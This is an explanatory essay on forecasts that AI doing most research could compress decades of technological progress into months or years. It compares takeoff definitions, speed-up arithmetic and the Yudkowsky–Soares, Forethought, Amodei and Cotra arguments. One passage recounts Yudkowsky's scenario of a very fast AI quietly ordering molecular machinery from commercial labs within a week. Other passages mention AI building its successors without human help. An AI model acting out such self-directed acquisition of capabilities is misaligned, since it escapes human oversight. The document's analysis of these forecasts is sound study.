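# Could AI-driven technological breakthroughs follow one another in months rather than years?

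## What it means for a decade of technology to arrive in months

Many people who forecast advanced artificial intelligence (AI) argue that once AI does most of the world's research, inventions and discoveries that would have taken human scientists decades could arrive within a few years, or on some accounts within months or days. These would include medicines, materials, machines and sources of energy as well as better computers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a century of technological progress in less than ten years as its central expectation. The paper comes from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.

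The idea behind such forecasts dates from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, since that is an intellectual activity too. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The passage, which Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reproduces, gives no timetable and covers only machine intelligence, not the further steps needed to get from a cleverer machine to a new drug or battery.

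### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work that skilled people can do, including research. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work.

Writers draw both lines in different places. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the policy research organisation RAND, list eight definitions of AGI. One requires human-level performance at most economically valuable work; a stricter one requires AI that matches the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. In a footnote to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Forethought sets its own bar at performance above at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The ability to do research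 matters most for the speed of technological progress. A system that could run an office but not plan an experiment might change the economy a good deal while leaving the pace of invention roughly the same.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) defines superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people. The paper adds that even such a system would not be omnipotent, and that nobody can be certain it would cure ageing.

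### From AI research to factories

Forecasts of very fast technological progress usually depend on three steps. First, AI automates AI research, which produces better AI. Better AI then speeds up research in other fields. Finally, the resulting technology speeds up production. Each step has its own "explosion", but people often use one name for all three.

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of AI progress that comes from AI doing AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes it as years of AI advances compressed into months or less. The automation has begun. The paper cites Anthropic's estimate that by August 2026 AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision. An explosion would need much more automation than that, and it would still happen inside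 AI companies.

A technology explosion is a large and sustained rise in the rate of technological progress across many fields, caused by AI research labour. It is driven by research effort, which is all the cognitive work that goes into research, measured by the number of human researchers who would contribute the same amount. Forethought expects research effort to grow enormously once AI systems can do the work of scientists, and technological progress to speed up as a result. Chan and colleagues are less sure. They write that even AI that is superhuman in every field might not speed up technology much, because scientists would still need time to run experiments, manufacturers would need supply chains for specialised materials, and companies would have to comply with regulation. Each of these could be a bottleneck, a necessary part of the work that limits the overall pace even when the other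 parts become much faster.

An industrial explosion is rapid growth in physical production once machines can build more machines with little human labour. Robots would mine the materials, make the parts, and assemble more robots and factories. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. This differs from fast invention, because an economy could double its stock of existing machines every year without discovering anything. But the two reinforce each other. Forethought expects the technology explosion to produce better robots, and the extra factories to make more chips and power plants, which would let more AI run.

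Each link can also fail separately. AI could improve very quickly while drug development continued at nearly its old speed, or laboratories could produce more designs than anyone could manufacture.

### Takeoff in capabilities and takeoff in impact

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or in which its effects on the world grow to match. The best-known division of takeoffs by speed comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, Bostrom distinguished the following:

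- a slow takeoff, over decades or centuries
- a moderate takeoff, over months or years
- a fast takeoff, over minutes to days

Bostrom considered how long it would take to get from human-level machine intelligence to radical superintelligence. He modeled the rate at which intelligence grows as the effort applied to improving the system divided by the system's resistance to improvement. Effort would rise as AGI attracted money and attention, and much faster after what he called crossover, the point when most of the improvement work comes from the system itself. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not exclude a slow one. The guide describes this argument as unconvincing, particularly its assumption that a human-level system would either be growing explosively already or be close to crossover.

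Writers define a fast takeoff differently. Six months is fast by Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition but moderate by Bostrom's. A duration also means little without its start and end points, which vary between writers. Cotton-Barratt and Ord allow takeoff to end either when AI far exceeds human ability in almost all areas or when AI does almost all economically productive work, and those two events could be years apart. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates 1.5 years at full speed from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

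Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, distinguishes how quickly AI's abilities improve around the time of AGI (capabilities takeoff) from how quickly AI's effects on a particular part of the world grow (impact takeoff). For capabilities, he asks when AI could readily automate a fifth of the economy's cognitive tasks, or all of them. Actual automation also depends on whether firms buy AI, trust it and have permission to use it. Impact can therefore take off at different times in different places. For example, an AI company can use a new model in its own research almost immediately, but a hospital would take longer to adopt it.

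Sarma and colleagues draw a similar distinction between disputes about how fast capability grows and disputes about how fast it spreads. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Full automation requires deployment as well as ability, which accounts for some of the 69-year difference. Wording probably accounts for some of it too, since framing the same definition differently can shift such answers by ten to fifteen years.

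Bostrom's categories describe only capabilities, so by his measure a takeoff could finish in an afternoon without changing any power station or pharmacy.

### The speed-up factor

To compare forecasts about technology, it helps to turn them all into one number. The speed-up factor is the number of years of progress, at the earlier pace, that take place in one calendar year:

speed-up factor = years of progress at the old pace ÷ calendar years taken

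If a decade of progress happens in one year, progress is 10 times as fast. If it happens in a month, progress is 120 times as fast, and if it happens in a day, 3,650 times as fast.

| Time taken for a decade of progress | Speed-up factor | Time taken for one old year of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3.3 | about 16 weeks |
| 1 year | 10 | about 5 weeks |
| 3 months | 40 | about 9 days |
| 1 month | 120 | about 3 days |
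| 1 week | about 520 | about 17 hours |
| 1 day | 3,650 | about 2.4 hours |

The table shows that a decade of technology in a day would be more than 300 times as fast as a decade in a year, so evidence for a decade in a year is hardly any evidence for a decade in a day. People sometimes overlook this difference when they speak of "years, months or even days" as if these were similar speeds.

Forethought illustrates a factor of 10 by replaying the twentieth century from 1925. About 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb, and astronauts reach the Moon in mid-1929. If we extend the exercise to a factor of 120, the Moon landing comes in May 1925. At 3,650, it comes on 5 January, but Apollo 11 took more than four days just to get from the launch pad to the lunar surface. A factor in the thousands is at least conceivable for ideas, but reaching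 it for things that have to be built and flown would require building and flying to change radically too.

The factor is also an average over fields, so it depends heavily on which fields are counted. Forethought expects the largest gains where researchers can advance by reasoning or simulation, as in mathematics and computer science, and smaller ones where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. It also defines "technological progress" broadly, to include scientific breakthroughs and other intellectual advances as well as new machines. It argues that, by this definition, the world could see a century of progress in a decade even if medicine did not advance. Estimating how soon a cancer treatment might arrive would therefore require a separate factor for medicine.

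### A burst or a sequence

A high factor produces a sequence of breakthroughs only if it lasts. Total progress is the factor multiplied by how long it lasts. A factor of 120 that lasts one week yields a little over two years of progress. If it lasts a month and then drops back to 1, the year contains about eleven years of progress. A steady factor of 11 would give the same total, but spread over the year instead of nearly all in one month. "A decade in a year" and "a century in a decade" describe the same pace, but the second lasts ten times as long.

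A speed-up might fade for ordinary reasons. AI researchers could work through a backlog of problems that needed only more thought, and then have to wait for new data. The feedback inside AI research could also be too weak to sustain itself. In Forethought's example, the first digital researchers double the performance of the next generation, but that generation makes its successor only 1.5 times better, so the process slows from the start. For rapid progress to continue, each doubling of research input must at least double the output, over many successive doublings.

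Genewein and colleagues note that growth in finite systems usually flattens into an S-shaped curve, and that nobody knows where the flattening would start for AI research. They still think it is more apt to picture a series of transformative changes, resulting from breakthroughs across many areas of science and technology, than a single jump when AGI arrives. They leave open whether the changes would be months or decades apart.

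Across science as a whole, important results already appear within months of one another because there are so many fields. The harder test is whether a single field that used to see a major advance every ten years could see one every year, a 10-fold speedup, or every three months, a 40-fold speedup.

### Three dates for one breakthrough

Two people can agree on every event and still disagree about how fast technology advanced, because a breakthrough has at least three dates: when researchers have the result, when a prototype works, and when the product is in wide use.

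Covid-19 vaccines show how far apart these dates can be. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within days. In November, about ten months later, trial results showed that the vaccine worked. It took until early 2022, two years after the genome was published, for half the world's population to complete a course of any Covid vaccine. The technology therefore took days if we count to the result, months if we count to a working prototype, and years if we count to wide use. Institutions also added delays. US regulators held their key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after its trial results. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests this may be because they must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

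If AI had cut Moderna's design work from days to minutes, that step would have been several hundred times faster, but vaccination would have started less than a week earlier. The design took only days, though, because biologists had already spent decades learning how to make this kind of vaccine. AI that shortened those decades would have made a far larger difference, which a timeline starting in January 2020 would leave out.

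The gap between invention and use varies with the technology. A proof is ready for use once someone has checked it, and software can spread within hours. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI run that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and the result needed no manufacturing. Vaccines are at the other extreme because, as Chan and colleagues point out, people must make and distribute them, then give them to recipients one by one.

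Forecasters fall roughly into three camps on how quickly AI could bring decades of technological progress. The first expects it to take days to months, because better thinking would reduce the number of experiments needed. The second expects a few years, because a huge increase in research effort could shorten delays but not remove them. The third expects many years, because the slowest research tasks would limit the overall pace. The camps disagree about how fast AI itself can improve, how far reasoning and simulation can replace experiments, how quickly laboratories can run the remaining experiments, and how long production takes.

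## The case for days to months: better thinking needs fewer experiments

The best-known defenders of the fastest timescale are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence. In 2008 Yudkowsky predicted that AI would at some point leap far ahead of people within weeks or hours, and then quickly produce advances that would take humans decades. He and Soares accept that an AI would still need experiments, but argue that if it could think much better, it would need far fewer of them and could find quicker ways to run the rest.

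### The waiting that remains

Yudkowsky and Soares begin by conceding that minds thinking a thousand times faster than ours would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies their 2025 book, they compare research to a three-hour shopping trip, two hours of which are spent on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the shopper still spends an hour picking out items. The whole trip takes 72 minutes, so it is only 2.5 times as fast. Even instant travel would make it only three times as fast.

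Suppose a decade of progress in some field consists of five years of thinking and five years of waiting for experiments. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would still need five years, so progress would be only twice as fast. To fit the decade into one month, it would also have to cut the waiting 60-fold, from five years to a month. So the case for days or months depends mostly on how much of the waiting an AI could remove.

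### Six substitutes for a slow experiment

Yudkowsky and Soares list six ways to avoid the delay caused by slow experiments. The simplest is to notice that existing observations already contain the answer. Their example is AI systems that learn to control robots, sometimes entirely in simulation. An AI might also find a quicker test that is just as reliable. To check a theory of gravity, for instance, physicists could wait years for a solar eclipse or compare clocks on satellites in less than a day.

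Another way is to replace one slow, reliable test with many fast, unreliable ones that run in parallel. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements, so a hundred quick tests can match a single test that is ten times as precise as each of them, and together they take no longer than one quick test. But averaging reduces only random error. If every quick test uses cells in a dish, even a million of them will not show what a drug does to a patient's liver after two years.

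An AI could also test many things in one complicated experiment and separate their effects afterwards. Human researchers already do this on a modest scale. For an AI that thinks very fast, the extra analysis would take less time than extra experiments.

Better equipment could speed up the experiments themselves. An AI might order a single bacterium that carries the genes to make many drugs, instead of asking a biology laboratory to make each one separately. Yudkowsky and Soares are especially interested in very small machines. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another page on the same website, they note that smaller machines can generally run faster. For example, kinesin, a protein that hauls cargo inside cells, takes up to 200 steps a second.

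Finally, an AI could skip a test by designing something that works whatever the result would have been. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest building a device that works under all ten of the best guesses about the facts. They point to the GPS satellites, which engineers equipped to keep time both with and without Einstein's correction for gravity and motion. This is easy when there is one yes-or-no question. But twenty independent yes-or-no questions have about a million combinations of answers, and a design that tolerates all of them may be too heavy or expensive to be useful, if it exists at all.

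Yudkowsky and Soares compare software with space probes to argue that people already trade more thinking for fewer experiments. Programmers can easily try a change, so they experiment constantly and fix whatever breaks. Engineers get only one launch for a probe, so they spend a long time getting it right and fit it with general-purpose instruments that they can control from Earth to run experiments someone thinks of later. They also mention the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early because researchers kept improving their methods. The probe is a good example of careful thought replacing repeated launches, but it is weaker evidence that thought saves time, because engineers also spend months shaking, heating and freezing a probe on the ground before launch.

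### General relativity

The main historical example is Einstein's general theory of relativity, which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that it took eight years for anyone to test the theory on new data. Astronomers did so during the eclipse of May 1919 by measuring how far the Sun bent starlight. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the wait did not delay real progress, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not. Scientists gave Einstein little credit for this because they already knew about the oddity. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a rule that only new observations count to be a crutch for people prone to hindsight bias or tempted to cheat, and they think a better reasoner could do without it.

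The eight years are misleading, though. Einstein finished the theory in November 1915, only three and a half years before the eclipse. In 1911, eight years before the eclipse, he had published a prediction from an earlier, incomplete version, and it was about half the correct value. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay *Einstein's Speed* (2008) points out that Einstein was lucky that several expeditions failed to get measurements while his prediction was wrong.

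In the essay, Yudkowsky argued that Einstein needed almost no new data on gravity to find general relativity, because he looked at the form that the other laws of physics share. For example, it seemed to Einstein that someone in a closed room should not be able to tell whether the room was accelerating or the rest of the universe was accelerating the other way. He also required the theory to conserve energy and momentum and to agree with his earlier work on motion and light. He then wrote down the simplest theory that met these requirements. Yudkowsky concluded that the known laws already held enough information to identify the new one, and that Einstein used this information far better than other physicists did.

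Yudkowsky also wrote that Einstein made no mistakes along the way that he needed experimental evidence to correct. In the comments, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied that Einstein had pursued a wrong theory from 1913 to 1915, and had given it up partly because it predicted only half of the unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit. Yudkowsky accepted the correction. Reasoning had narrowed Einstein's options to a few theories, and an observation that was already decades old helped him choose among them. The episode still supports the idea that old data can sometimes replace a new experiment, but gives less support to the idea that a good enough reasoner hardly needs data.

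Yudkowsky himself warned in the essay that history remembers the scientists who reached the truth first from little evidence, but that many others have tried armchair reasoning and failed. He advised people to rely on it only where experiments are very costly or dangerous.

### "That Alien Message"

The next day Yudkowsky published *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story about how much a superior mind could learn from very little. In the story, stars begin to flicker in a code, transmitting a grid of some four million bits over about seven weeks. Earth's people, who have an average IQ of 140, study it for ten years before the next grid arrives. The grids turn out to be frames of a video from a universe with different physics. After four frames, people understand that physics well enough to predict the fifth almost exactly. Much later they work out that the senders are slow and not very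 bright, and they find a way to act in the senders' world. This takes half a billion years on Earth, which is three days for the senders.

The senders stand for us, and the people on Earth stand for a superintelligence. Yudkowsky went on to claim that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, although it might still consider Newton's theory more likely. Calculating an acceleration takes at least three frames.

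He accepted that such inference has a mathematical limit. On average, one bit of data can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. That limit is generous, since twenty bits could in principle narrow a million equally likely hypotheses down to one. But repeated or irrelevant data add nothing.

In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, titotal (2023), a computational physicist who blogs under that name, argues that those two conditions matter a great deal in practice. In titotal's view, a video soon becomes repetitive, so frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. The video also lacks the most important facts. Two apples attract each other, but a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder, and no webcam could detect the attraction. To measure it between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish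 needed lead balls of about 160 kg, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. titotal also invites readers to study pictures of an apple and some grass, and later reveals that both are computer graphics, made by software that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

This criticism targets a stronger claim than Yudkowsky's. He wrote that the AI would consider general relativity, while the physicist titotal asks whether it could deduce and use the theory. However, an engineer needs the stronger claim to hold, because an AI considering ten theories must still find an observation that tells them apart. Titotal also grants that no real AGI would have so little evidence, and that an AI with the same experimental results as people could work out the laws of physics much faster than they did.

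### Molecular machinery in a week

Signals in the human brain travel slowly, and Yudkowsky estimated in his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) that the laws of physics would allow a brain that computes a million times faster. Such a mind would get through a year of thought every 31 seconds and about 19,000 years in a week. The outside world would seem almost frozen to it, so it would look for the quickest way to get faster tools.

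Yudkowsky had in mind molecular nanotechnology, or machinery with parts the size of molecules. He imagined that an AI could take "on the order of a week" to obtain it through ordinary commercial laboratories, some of which already advertised 72-hour turnaround. After that, the AI could work at the speed of its new tools instead of the speed of human hands.

Nearly all of that week is laboratory work and delivery. The week begins only after the AI can already solve the main scientific problem behind the design, and it leaves no time for failed attempts. If each attempt took a week and the AI needed fifty, one after another, the project would take about a year. Yudkowsky presented the scenario as something he had imagined, and thought a smarter mind might well find a better route. The scenario illustrates the reasonable point that no law of nature requires a fast mind to keep using slow tools,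 but it includes no estimate of how many attempts a real project would take.

### The argument, premise by premise

The whole argument has six premises:

1. AI will come to think far faster and better than human researchers. This is an empirical forecast.
2. Waiting for the physical world will then take up most of the time that research still needs. This is arithmetic, if the first premise is true.
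3. Existing data can answer many of the questions that people would now settle by experiment. Mathematics allows this, but whether it is true in a given field is an empirical matter.
4. Quicker, parallel or combined tests can replace most of the slow experiments that remain. This is empirical.
5. Designers can work around whatever is still unknown. This is also empirical, and it depends on the product.
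6. There is a short path from today's laboratories to much faster tools. This is empirical, and nobody has yet shown such a path.

Only the first premise is about how good AI becomes. The other five are about getting from better AI to new technology. Even people who expect both steps to be fast differ on timing. *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, from the research group Epoch AI, quotes the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who expects molecular nanotechnology or something equally futuristic a year or two after a vast population of superhuman AI agents starts working.

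### From theories to materials

General relativity is an unusually favourable case for the third premise. The theory fits in a short equation, and other laws of physics leave little room to adjust it. Someone developing a battery or a drug usually knows the relevant laws of physics already but lacks many particular facts, such as how quickly one electrolyte breaks down at 60°C or whether one molecule damages the liver. Einstein's kind of reasoning about the general form of physical laws does not supply these facts. If nobody has measured them, the AI has to calculate them or run the test. The wait for the 1919 eclipse was also harmless partly because nobody was trying to build anything that depended on the result, and the GPS satellites came more than half a century later.

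Yudkowsky's chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic contains an answer to this objection, although he wrote the passage about predicting what an AI will do. He observed that civil engineers only have to design one bridge that they know will carry 30-ton vehicles, and they can add a safety margin. They don't have to predict whether any given structure would carry that load. Similarly, an AI could choose parts it already understood instead of learning every fact about every material, and if one route required a slow experiment, it could look for another. Yudkowsky and Soares say much the same on their website. They accept that the need for data may slow an AI down, but expect the effect to be much weaker than it seems.

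This answer works best for products made from familiar parts. Engineers can trust the safety margin that extra steel gives a bridge because others have been testing steel for well over a century. But new technology often involves materials or molecules that nobody has tested, and a safety margin is not always available. A double dose of a drug, for example, may be poisonous. Yudkowsky himself added that proving even a rough minimum, such as "at least 30 tons", may take much of the same theoretical understanding as an exact calculation.

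## The case for a few years: far more research effort with some delays

A less extreme forecast is that roughly a century of technological progress would fit into the ten years after AI takes over most research. The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse make the most detailed argument for it in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, written for Forethought. They accept that experiments, equipment and drug trials would slow research. But they think it more likely than not that research effort would grow enough to make progress at least ten times as fast anyway.

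### How research effort turns into technology

MacAskill and Moorhouse start from an equation that economists call an idea production function, which relates the pace of progress to the number of researchers:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ ÷ A^β

S is research effort, A is the level of technology reached so far, and α is a constant that sets the scale. The exponents λ (lambda) and β (beta) determine how quickly extra effort loses its effect.

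λ is below 1 because researchers who work at the same time sometimes duplicate each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse set it at 0.75, so 100 times as many researchers make progress only about 30 times as fast. β reflects the fact that people tend to find the easy ideas first. At their value of 2.4, doubling the level of technology cuts the pace to less than a fifth unless effort rises to compensate. They take these values from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who estimated that the effective number of researchers grew about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020 while the pace of progress stayed roughly the same.

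The model measures technology by total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. If research effort grows by 4% a year, roughly its past rate, productivity grows by 1.25% a year. A century of that growth makes the economy about 3.5 times as productive, so "a century in a decade" means achieving the same increase in ten years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate in two steps how much research effort this would take. Effort must first jump about 21.5-fold, which makes progress ten times as fast. It must then grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, because people would use up the easy ideas ten times as fast. Ten years of such growth multiplies effort by another 29, for a total increase of about 620-fold, which they round to "600 or more". The sudden jump is a simplification. If effort instead rises smoothly from its old level, the same equation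 gives an increase of about 2,700-fold.

### What happens if effort grows less

The conservative projection in Forethought's paper is far above either number. It assumes that a shortage of electric power has stopped companies from using more computing power to train AI, and that AI's improvement of itself does not set off a feedback loop. AI software still becomes 2.5 times as efficient each year, and the computing power available to run it doubles. Together these make research effort five times as large each year, or about ten million times as large after a decade. An aggressive projection, with the feedback loop, reaches a hundred trillion. (A later passage in the paper gives ten billion for what seems to be the conservative case, but the model uses ten million.)

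MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a ten-million-fold rise would produce more than 300 years of progress in the decade. Solving their equation for smooth growth gives a slightly lower figure, and also shows what would happen if effort grew less:

| Rise in research effort over ten years | Years of progress in that decade |
|---|---|
| 10-fold | about 20 |
| 100-fold | about 43 |
| 1,000-fold | about 80 |
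| 10,000-fold | about 125 |
| 10-million-fold | about 280 |

The result is not very sensitive to the projection. If the projection is 1,000 times too high, and the true figure is 10,000 rather than ten million, the result is still more than a century of progress.

The speed-up would also take time to build. If research effort grew fivefold each year, progress would be about 3 times as fast as before after one year, 9 times after two years and 20 times after three. It would then level off at about 40 times, or a decade of progress every three months, because ideas would be getting harder to find as quickly as effort grew.

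These numbers are extrapolated far beyond the evidence, though. The value of λ is an assumption, because it is hard to measure for a whole economy. Bloom and colleagues then estimated β from a period in which research effort grew about 20-fold, and nobody has observed what happens when it grows ten-million-fold. The error could go in either direction. Ekerdt and Wu, cited by MacAskill and Moorhouse, attribute about half of the apparent duplication to a decline in researchers' average ability as the profession expanded. Copies of an AI would not get worse as their number grew, so λ might be closer to 1 for them, which would make progress faster.

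### Adding laboratories to the model

The basic equation treats research as pure thought, so MacAskill and Moorhouse also try a version in which thinking counts for 70% of research effort, and physical labour and equipment for 30%. The split matches the share of research spending that goes on labour. If the physical part does not grow, thinking has to grow about 80,000-fold, on a smooth path, to produce a century of progress in a decade. That is more than the 10,000-fold they allow for in the main text, but less than a hundredth of their conservative projection.

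This version is favourable to AI because it assumes that extra thinking can make up for missing equipment without limit, though with diminishing returns. Under that assumption, ten million times as many chemists sharing the same fume cupboards would still make chemistry much faster. The economist Benjamin Jones has modelled the less favourable case, in which the scarce input limits how fast research can go.

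MacAskill and Moorhouse get a much weaker result from a variant that the economist Phil Trammell suggested to them. In this variant, researchers first divide up all the work they can do in parallel, until almost all the remaining steps must be done one after another. Each tenfold rise in effort then adds a fixed amount to the pace of progress instead of multiplying it. By the end of the decade, after a ten-million-fold rise in effort, progress is only about 13 times as fast as before. The average over the ten years would be about 7 times the earlier pace, so the decade would contain around 70 years of progress. Even this estimate leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that under these assumptions the case "no longer seems clear".

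The aggressive projection multiplies AI research effort by a further ten million. Under the same assumptions, this raises the final speedup only from 13 times to 25 times. So the forecast depends less on the size of the AI workforce than on how much of research consists of steps that must be done in sequence.

### Can mathematics stand in for medicine?

MacAskill and Moorhouse give three reasons why experiments would probably not prevent a century of progress in a decade. One is that overall progress is an average, so fast fields such as mathematics could make up for a standstill in medicine.

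The arithmetic is right. If medicine made up a fifth of all progress and did not speed up at all, the other fields would need to go only about 12 times as fast to bring the average up to 10 times. But the model measures progress by productivity, and a theorem raises productivity only once somebody uses it to make or do something. Johann Radon published the mathematics behind CT scanning in 1917, but no patient had a CT scan until 1971.

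Overall productivity is also not a simple average of productivity across fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse note in a footnote that a sector can shrink as it becomes more productive, if people don't want much more of what it makes. Farming was once one of the largest employers in the United States and now accounts for less than 1% of the country's output. If AI made mathematics take almost no effort, further gains there might barely affect overall productivity. Extra discoveries in mathematics can therefore make up for missing ones in medicine in a count of discoveries, but only partly in a measure of productivity, and they don't help someone waiting for a treatment.

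Abundant AI thought would also make each experiment more useful. If laboratory time were scarce, it would be worth having AI do the equivalent of millions of years of human work to choose the best experiment and analyse the results. AI could learn more from old data too. Companies would have strong incentives to build more laboratories, where people would do the work under AI direction until robots could take over.

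This argument is convincing where researchers waste many experiments or could run more of them at once. It is less convincing where experiments are slow and have to be done one after another. Suppose people would need ten rounds of a year-long animal study to develop a treatment, and careful planning by an AI cuts that to three. That removes most of the waiting, but makes development only a little over three times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, the AI would have to succeed in the first round.

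Finally, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AIs doing research would have advantages no human has. The human brain did not evolve to do science. An AI could train for the equivalent of a million years on a branch of mathematics that is only five years old, become expert in many fields, and work on one problem for thousands of human lifetimes. Their best existing example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. They estimate that experimental methods, at their current rate, would have taken 80 years to produce what AlphaFold produced in one.

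AlphaFold shows that a prediction can sometimes replace a great deal of laboratory work, but it mostly gives the final shape of a protein and leaves out some details that matter for how a drug works. The other advantages make AI better at thinking, which would already be the most plentiful part of research. They would shorten the wait for experiments only if better ideas reduced the number of experiments needed. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument also depends on such a reduction. MacAskill and Moorhouse need a much smaller one, because their forecast leaves years for experiments rather than weeks.

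### Fifty to a hundred years of biology in five to ten

Biology is a harder test than mathematics because so much of it depends on living things. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, used to work as a biologist. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicts that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, a speed-up of about 10 times.

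His timeline starts with the arrival of what he calls powerful AI, a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. Millions of copies, which he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", would run at 10 to 100 times human speed. They would have no bodies, but they could operate laboratory equipment and tell people which experiments to run.

To estimate what such a country could achieve, Amodei borrows an idea from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring another pilot, so economists say that the marginal return to pilots is low. He proposes asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way: how much does being smarter help with a particular task, and how soon? He lists five things that could limit the answer:

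- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells grow and animals age at their own pace, and many experiments build on earlier ones.
- **A lack of data.** Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, and even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can.
- **Constraints from people.** Laws, habits and the need to avoid harming anyone can all slow a technology that already works.
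- **Physical laws.** No amount of intelligence would let a signal travel faster than light.

Most of these limits can loosen over time. An AI might at first have to wait for animal experiments, then invent a way to learn the same thing from cells in a dish. Amodei expects AI to get around them gradually, though never completely.

Amodei bases his factor of 10 on his view that about one major discovery a year accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. These discoveries are usually tools or techniques, such as gene sequencing, the gene-editing method CRISPR and mRNA vaccines. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than the number of experiments. Many also came later than they could have. Scientists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit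 genes. Since most such discoveries do not depend on one another, Amodei expects that many more brilliant researchers could make them in parallel.

The CRISPR example supports him on discovery, although a missed idea always looks more obvious afterwards. It is less encouraging about treatment. British regulators approved the first CRISPR therapy in late 2023, eleven years after researchers showed they could direct the system to cut chosen stretches of DNA. AI could have saved much of the 25 years before that demonstration by noticing the possibility sooner, but it would have needed other ways to shorten the eleven years that followed.

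Amodei responds that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. Drugs with large effects get through faster. If a very good drug took about a year from start to finish, and each disease needed only a few tries, many diseases could go through the process at once within his 5 to 10 years. That is plausible for an infection, where a trial can show results within months, but less so for his suggestion that human lifespan might double to 150, which nobody could confirm directly within a decade. He acknowledges that researchers would probably need reliable early measures of ageing.

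Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of biological progress in one year, yet he is open to 1,000 years of it in 5 to 10. At ten years, both amount to a 100-fold speed-up, but he treats them differently because he expects an unavoidable delay at the start. Researchers must build equipment, run experiments and correct their mistakes a certain number of times, which could take up most of a single year. Over ten years, the same delay matters much less, and many projects can run at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise allow for a fixed lag of a few years, which would delay the decade of rapid progress they describe but not prevent it.

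Amodei still expects powerful AI soon. His January 2026 essay on its risks, *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeats his earlier definition of it and, in a passage that Lockwood quotes, says AI might be only one or two years from building its own successor without human help. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his view that AI will be better than people at "essentially everything" within a few years if the current trend continues, which he says is not certain. In February 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he still put the country of geniuses just a few years away. If he is right, the 5 to 10 years will start soon, but they will still take as long.

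### Radical technology in a year or two

Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, expects faster results. In the passage that Epoch AI quotes, she says technologies including spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light would probably arrive a year or two after superhuman AIs start inventing.

Cotra describes the steps leading up to this on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. AI research reaches "parity" when losing the AIs would slow it more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would speed it up. She expects about a year between the two, because at parity millions of researchers would in effect be working on AI instead of thousands. The resulting systems would need far less data to learn new skills, including controlling robots, running mines and making chips.

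In a February 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra guessed that once AIs were better than any expert at remote work, they could take a year or two to control enough machinery to produce more of themselves, with people building the first robots for them. She said she was very uncertain about how hard this would be.

These steps explain why AI might soon have enormous ability and the physical means to use it, but not how much work a particular invention would take. Accelerating a one-tonne spacecraft to 90% of the speed of light, for instance, would take about as much energy as all the world's power stations generate in a year, even with no losses, and someone would have to supply that energy as well as design the craft. Molecular nanotechnology needs far less energy, but nobody knows how many failed attempts it would take to build a working machine. This is why Epoch AI has called for separate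 estimates for each technology.

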